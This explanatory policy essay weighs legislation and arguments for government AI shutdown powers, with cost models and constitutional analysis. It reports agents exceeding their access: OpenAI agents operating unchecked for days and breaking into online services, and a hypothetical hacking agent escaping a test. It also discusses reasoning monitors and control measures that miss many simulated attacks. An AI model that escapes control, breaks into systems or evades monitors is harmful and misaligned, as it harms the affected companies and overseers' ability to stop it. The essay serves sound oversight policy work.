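A company might try to avoid the test by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and there would be so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think large developers would still need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear with them first.

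An industry body with legal powers could also set binding rules for companies. Lawfare describes a proposal, under consideration in the US executive branch, for a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. It would enforce its own rules, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The Cato Institute points to FINRA, which does similar work for American stockbrokers. Such a body could draw on the industry's expertise, but critics fear the industry would come to control it.

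### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, would combine company selection with a compute threshold. Its text is dated 22 July, the day before the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced. The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier before.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
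| Large | Also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in that period | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety at least every six months |

The bill would cover many risks that a list of uses leaves out. Developers would have to report incidents including theft of a model's weights and loss of control. Large developers would also have to send summaries to the government, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

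The compute threshold would still miss a company that spent $20 billion on thousands of smaller models, since none of them would cross 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If efficient training made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk would be catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

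A provisional order could last up to 45 days. If the Secretary issued one on 1 March 2027, it would lapse on 15 April unless a final order replaced it. If the developer applied for a hearing on 11 March, the last day allowed, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require.

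The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users or purposes, for example by barring a model from running physical equipment but letting people keep using it to write emails. So the bill would select companies by their size and training compute, but an order could restrict a model by use.

By default, an order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on that model's answers. This would close part of the gap that distillation leaves in compute thresholds. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. On a plain reading, a hospital that had independently downloaded and adapted the model would not have to obey the order, even though its version would be covered.

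It therefore matters that the bill largely leaves regulation of AI use to the states. It would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers, but they could still regulate the businesses that deploy AI. Montana could restore its deleted requirement that infrastructure companies be able to disconnect their AI. The hospital would be safer under the FRONTIER Act if its own state had such a rule.

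### Four cases compared

The differences are clearest in four hypothetical cases. A small firm has trained a specialised AI to balance a regional power grid. One of the largest developers runs a chatbot for 100 million people. A hacking agent has escaped from a test at the same developer and is attacking other companies. A hospital has downloaded an open-weight model and uses it to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, a use on the EU list.

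Officials need someone on the premises to disconnect the systems at the grid and the hospital, and only rules about uses reliably provide that person. They need the developer to deal with the escaped agent, since a list of uses would not identify anyone they could order to act. They need both approaches for the chatbot, because the developer can repair the model for everyone, while a bank that uses it to judge loan applications can stop doing so without waiting for the repair. A government that used only one approach would leave at least one of these systems without anyone it could usefully order to stop it.

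| Case | Rules about technical make-up | Rules about uses | Rules about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid controller | Not covered, because training took too little computing | Covered if it protects the grid's safety; the grid company disconnects it | Not covered, because its maker is too small |
| Large chatbot | Covered; the developer restricts it or shuts it down | Covered only for listed uses; each business stops its own | Covered; the developer restricts it or shuts it down |
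| Escaped hacking agent | Covered if its model crosses the threshold and the law includes internal use; the developer ends its programs | Not covered, because hacking is not a listed use | Covered if the law includes internal use; the developer ends its programs |
| Open-weight model in a hospital | Covered if large enough; the developer stops supplying it but can't reach the hospital's copy | Covered; the hospital stops using it | Covered if the developer is large enough; it can't reach the hospital's copy either |

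## Should governments hold a shutdown power?

Deciding which AI systems a law should cover leaves open whether officials should be able to switch any of them off. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored the American kill-switch bill, wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), on the website of Ted Lieu's office. The case for such a power depends on five premises:

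1. Some AI systems could cause harm faster than ordinary law can respond.
2. Developers won't always stop them in time.
3. Officials can recognise these emergencies.
4. A shutdown order would work.
5. The power would do more good than harm, even allowing for mistakes and abuse.

Anyone who rejects one of these premises can oppose an emergency power and still support a weaker measure, such as requiring developers to be able to stop their own systems.

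### Harm that outruns ordinary law

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), also from Ted Lieu's office. California sued almost four months later. Under the EU's product-safety rules, a company can have 15 working days to recall a dangerous system, starting only after a regulator has finished its evaluation.

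The main objection is that ordinary law can also move quickly. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the day somebody asks for it, without hearing the other side, and the order can last 14 days. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek within two days of announcing its questions. A new power may also have been unnecessary for the incidents so far. Michael Vermeer, who studied for RAND how to stop a rogue AI, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that local measures such as unplugging a cable could be enough for them.

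But these legal routes are fast only when the facts fit a law written for another purpose. A privacy regulator can act only on misuse of personal data, and export controls apply only when there is a foreign user or destination. A court order is more flexible, but a victim can't ask for one until it knows who the attacker is, and a judge may want more evidence than anyone has on the first day.

The premise is therefore sound, but it supports fast reporting at least as strongly as fast orders. The American bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which could cancel out the speed of its shutdown power.

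### Developers that don't stop

Anthropic did not agree to withdraw Fable when officials wanted it offline in June 2026. This shows that a developer may resist, but it does not clearly support a shutdown power, because later tests suggested that the danger was smaller than officials feared.

More generally, Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that is trivial to build, because shutting down a system disrupts their business and helps their competitors. For example, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue loses about $55 million for each day it is completely offline. Suppose its engineers think there is a 1% chance that an agent will do $10 billion of damage to other companies by tomorrow. The expected damage is $100 million, so society would be better off if the developer shut down for the day. But if the developer expects to pay for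 only a tenth of the damage through lawsuits, its expected loss from staying online is $10 million, which is less than it would lose by shutting down.

However, developers can act much sooner than any official. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the July attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

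Monitors miss a lot, however. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and only eight were caught every time. The independent evaluator METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

A government shutdown power would help if the developer knew about the danger and kept going, or if a victim found an attack first and the developer didn't believe the victim. Such cases are probably rare, but they are the ones in which relying on the developer works worst. The power wouldn't help with an attack that nobody has noticed.

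Some people in the industry want a rule that applies to every developer. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, floated mandatory kill switches in September. If every developer had to build and maintain one, paying for it wouldn't put any company at a disadvantage. But a company that received a shutdown order would still lose customers to rivals that hadn't.

### Recognising an emergency

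Klaassen and Frazier published their criticism of kill-switch proposals in October 2026, after the summer's incidents had alarmed politicians and the public. They call it "dangerously unclear" who would decide to use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The two proposals now before legislators answer some of these questions on paper, but all three criticisms still have merit.

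The American bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security but doesn't specify whose technical judgement the Secretary should trust. Parts of the government can disagree, as they apparently did in June over how well Fable's safeguards worked.

It can be just as unclear what to shut down. In the July attack, officials might have stopped the agents involved, every test that used the same models, or any public product built on them. Stopping the agents would have affected almost nobody outside OpenAI. Shutting down a public product could have cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the attack, and might not have stopped the agents.

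*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order, which is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. A new law could set a standard for when a shutdown is justified, such as a minimum number of deaths, but officials would still have to apply it with incomplete evidence. Mark Nitzberg, who runs a Berkeley research centre on safe AI, told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

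Supporters can reply that governments already use similar powers when they recall food or ground aircraft. They could also borrow OpenAI's rule of pausing first unless someone shows that the alarm is false. That rule would be reasonable for one suspicious account or one test, but reckless for a model that hospitals depend on, because the pause itself could hurt people.

Political pressure will tend to make officials order too many shutdowns. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. A minister who leaves a dangerous model running will get most of the blame for the result, while one who shuts down a harmless model can say that it was better to be safe, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

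Officials can probably recognise an attack under way that investigators have traced to a particular company. There is much less reason to trust them to recognise a danger before anyone has seen it cause harm, which is when a shutdown order would be most valuable.

### Orders that stop at the border

In September 2026 the British government rejected the shutdown power that MPs and peers had proposed. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, gives the main reason: blocking a model in Britain wouldn't stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Britons would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created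 in the US".

A single service may also run in several countries. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* warns that a British order might stop one part of it while the rest kept running abroad, and might disable unrelated services too.

The campaign group ControlAI, which had already published its case for the amendment, helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel propose it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel's warning that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that Britain isn't prepared for it. Sobel also argued that a country without an AI kill switch isn't sovereign. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed the Lords version, called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort.

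A British order still wouldn't work in Virginia, but the Cabinet Office's objection also overlooks part of the clause's purpose. If a faulty agent in a data centre outside London were attacking water companies, a minister with the power could close the data centre, regardless of what was being developed in California. The power would do much less against a deliberate attacker, who could rent machines in another country in advance. It would mainly help against accidents, careless operators and attackers who hadn't planned for it.

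Sobel also hoped that British law could lead to international rules. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support Sobel's separate bill to ban developing superintelligent AI, but was exploring narrower measures on national security. The inspection power over foreign developers that Smith criticised in October appears to be one of these, though a power to inspect models is much weaker than a power to shut them down.

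A shutdown order works far better when it comes from the developer's home country. The American order in June took two models offline worldwide, although it too could not have recalled copies if Anthropic had published the weights. In a paper responding to the order, researchers at the University of Surrey advise mid-sized countries to run frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". They also advise governments to negotiate guarantees of access with one another, since a commercial contract offers less protection.

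Both recommendations are sensible for a country whose hospitals use American models, but they would make an American shutdown less effective. If Britain ran its own copy of a model that turned out to be dangerous, the US government would have to persuade the British government to shut it down. An access guarantee would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and the two governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency.

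### What governments have agreed so far

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good. Britain will seek agreement on the compact in 2027, during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

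The aim of allowing people to step in is close to a shutdown capability, but the announcement doesn't propose letting one country order another to stop a system. This fits the Cabinet Office's view that a purely domestic shutdown switch achieves little. Britain has therefore rejected a national power and so far offered only principles instead. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may be more specific.

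The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House statement refers to "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement refers to "AI". A more serious difference is that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries will also speed up work on military crisis communications.

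An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If escaped agents from an American laboratory attacked Chinese banks, US officials could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before anyone retaliated. They could also ask China to disconnect a system in a Shanghai data centre. China would have no duty to comply and would have to decide whether the request was honest or an attempt to disable a competitor.

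Nuclear safety provides a precedent for starting with information sharing. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Agreeing to share warnings is much easier than letting other countries decide when a reactor should close. A similar AI treaty could also require countries to investigate another country's request within hours, and to isolate the AI system if the evidence supports the request.

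### Internet shutdowns as evidence of misuse

Governments already have a comparable power over the internet, and many use it freely. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. Myanmar had 85 and India 84. Shutdowns were most common during armed conflicts, followed by protests. Governments usually say they are protecting public safety or stopping false rumours, but some have also used the power outside emergencies, cutting connections during school exams to prevent cheating.

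Something similar has happened with AI on a small scale. In June 2025 several Chinese companies turned off photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exam, so that candidates couldn't photograph a question and get the answer. The measure was narrow, temporary and arguably reasonable, but it shows that a shutdown capability can soon serve purposes other than preventing catastrophe.

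The comparison with internet shutdowns fails in several ways. Turning off the internet stops people from calling for help, reading the news and organising a protest, but people who lose one AI model can still do all of these and can usually switch to another model. Many of the countries on Access Now's list also lack independent courts, although India's courts do review shutdowns. Finally, the count leaves out shutdowns that officials considered and rejected, and it doesn't measure how many of the 296 had a good reason.

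AI shutdowns could be worse than internet shutdowns in one respect, because an order to an AI developer can cut off users everywhere, while an internet shutdown normally affects one country or region. A government that disliked a model's answers about an election could pressure a single company instead of blocking thousands of websites.

Democracies can misuse their powers too. A federal court has found that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was retaliation for the company's speech. The internet figures are good evidence that governments stretch shutdown powers, but we can't reliably infer from them how often a democracy with strong courts would misuse such a power over AI.

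### Speech, property and due process

An American company that received a shutdown order could raise three constitutional objections.

In a 2000 case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less certain that it also protects model weights, which nobody can read, or answers that no person wrote. The government's reason for acting would matter a great deal. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, because Congress was concerned about data collection, not particular opinions. By the same reasoning, a court would probably let officials stop a model that was breaking into computers. An order against a model for explaining something dangerous would be harder to defend, and one against a model for insulting the president would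 almost certainly fail.

The property objection is that the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. A temporary shutdown might not count as a taking. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. If officials ordered a company to delete its model weights, the company would have a stronger claim because it would lose the property for good.

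Due process normally requires a fair hearing before the government takes something away, but courts allow officials to act first in an emergency. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close dangerous coal mines immediately. Mine owners could then ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The American AI bill also sets a five-day limit for reconsideration, but no reply counts as a refusal, which gives the company less protection.

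These objections don't rule out a shutdown power, but they favour one with a narrow trigger, reversible measures and a prompt hearing. In Britain, a company could rely on similar rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, and a court would weigh them against public safety.

### Attackers who seize the switch

Attackers could also target a shutdown mechanism. An opinion article in CyberScoop calls mandatory kill switches a "backdoor", a deliberate weakness that criminals will try to exploit. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that let the US government keep copies of the keys. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also opposes the American bill on security grounds.

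Wiretapping is a better example than the Clipper Chip of how attackers can exploit access built for governments. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build in a way for the police to listen to calls, and in 2024 Chinese hackers reportedly got into the systems that handle wiretap requests. The Clipper Chip's best-known flaw let users escape government eavesdropping, but didn't give attackers a way to eavesdrop.

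An attacker who hacks a shutdown mechanism should only be able to cause an outage, whereas one who hacks a wiretap system can hear private conversations. A law that has officials send shutdown orders to the company doesn't necessarily give attackers a new way in, because developers have to be able to stop their own models anyway, but a device that officials could operate remotely would.

The safety of a shutdown power also depends on its design. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could stop unless it received an authorised message each minute. An attacker could shut down the chips by blocking these messages, without forging any. More limited controls are safer. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. If a company authorised different staff to use each control, a thief with one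 stolen password might be able to stop an agent but not the whole account.

An attacker might be able to cause a shutdown without tampering with the shutdown mechanism. A hostile government that wanted to deprive American companies of a good tool for finding security flaws could make the tool appear to have gone rogue, so that US officials would shut it down.

### How the verdict depends on false alarms

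Whether a shutdown power is worth having depends heavily on how often officials mistake a harmless model for a dangerous one. Suppose, for example, officials receive 100 alarming reports about powerful models each year. One describes a real emergency that would cause $10 billion of damage if nobody acted, and the other 99 are false alarms.

Officials recognise a real emergency 90% of the time. A full shutdown prevents $6 billion of the damage but costs the developer and its customers $500 million, whether or not the emergency is real. A narrow restriction, such as removing the model's access to outside tools, prevents $3 billion and costs $50 million.

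If officials mistake 5% of the harmless reports for emergencies, they will issue about 4.95 mistaken orders a year and 0.9 correct ones. If every order is a full shutdown, the expected annual benefit is 0.9 × $6 billion, or $5.4 billion. The 5.85 orders cost $500 million each, or about $2.9 billion in total, which leaves a net benefit of about $2.5 billion a year.

| Harmless reports mistaken for emergencies | Orders a year | Net benefit with full shutdowns | Net benefit with narrow restrictions |
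|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | $4.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 5% | 5.9 | $2.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 10% | 10.8 | Zero | $2.2 billion |
| 20% | 20.7 | −$5.0 billion | $1.7 billion |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, full shutdowns do exactly as much harm as good. Even at 5%, five of every six orders target a harmless model, because real emergencies are rare. Narrow restrictions remain worthwhile at every rate in the table, while full shutdowns are clearly better only when officials are very accurate.

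The result also depends on the size of the disaster. If the one real emergency would cause $1 trillion of damage and a shutdown would still prevent 60% of it, officials could shut down all 100 models at a cost of $50 billion and prevent $600 billion of damage. This explains much of the disagreement about shutdown powers. People who expect AI to threaten human survival can accept almost any number of false alarms, while people who expect ordinary accidents can accept very few. It is also a reason not to let officials decide alone, since anyone can justify a shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster.

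The example leaves out some effects of false alarms. A company that has lost $500 million after reporting something harmless will be slower to report again, and after several false alarms, the public may ignore a real warning.

### Comparing the safeguards

Five safeguards could reduce these mistakes, and they work best in combination.

**Independent authorisation** prevents abuse most directly, because somebody outside the government has to agree. The drawback is delay. American surveillance law deals with this in intelligence cases by letting the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps at once, provided the government applies to a special court within seven days. An AI law could do the same for shutdown orders. The judge would need technical advisers who worked for neither the company nor the department that issued the order.

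When a government publishes its reasons for a shutdown order, other developers can learn what to fix and the public can judge whether the order was honest. The published reasons can also help attackers if they describe a flaw that still exists. Officials could publish the model's name, the legal ground and the scope of the order immediately, and the technical details once the flaw is fixed.

**Automatic expiry** forces officials to justify a shutdown again or let it end. India's rules limit each internet suspension to 15 days, and its Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the authorities must publish their orders. These safeguards aren't enough on their own, because officials sit on the committees that review the orders and governments can issue a new order when one expires. People in Kashmir went without fast mobile internet for 18 months. An expiry date on an AI shutdown order would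 be much more useful if only a judge could extend it.

**Compensation** makes a mistaken shutdown order expensive for the government, which encourages it to keep orders narrow. It could also encourage companies to report problems. The United States pays farmers for poultry that it orders them to destroy during bird-flu outbreaks, partly so that they report sick birds early. Paying every AI developer would reward careless ones, so the government could pay only if an independent review found that the danger wasn't real or that the developer wasn't at fault. Customers such as hospitals have a better claim than the developer because they had no control over the model.

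**Restart rules** set out what a company must do before its model can return to service. After two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019. It let the aircraft fly again 20 months later, after publishing the design changes and pilot training it required, so airlines knew what had to change. Fable came back much sooner, but officials gave other developers no comparable list to follow.

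A restart is possible only if the model still exists. If officials have made a mistake, a stored model can be running again within hours, while training a replacement for a deleted one may take months. Legal rights for some future AI systems could be another reason to prefer suspension to deletion. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) conclude that US law would then nearly always allow a reversible suspension that stores the system's weights and current state, but might not allow permanent deletion.
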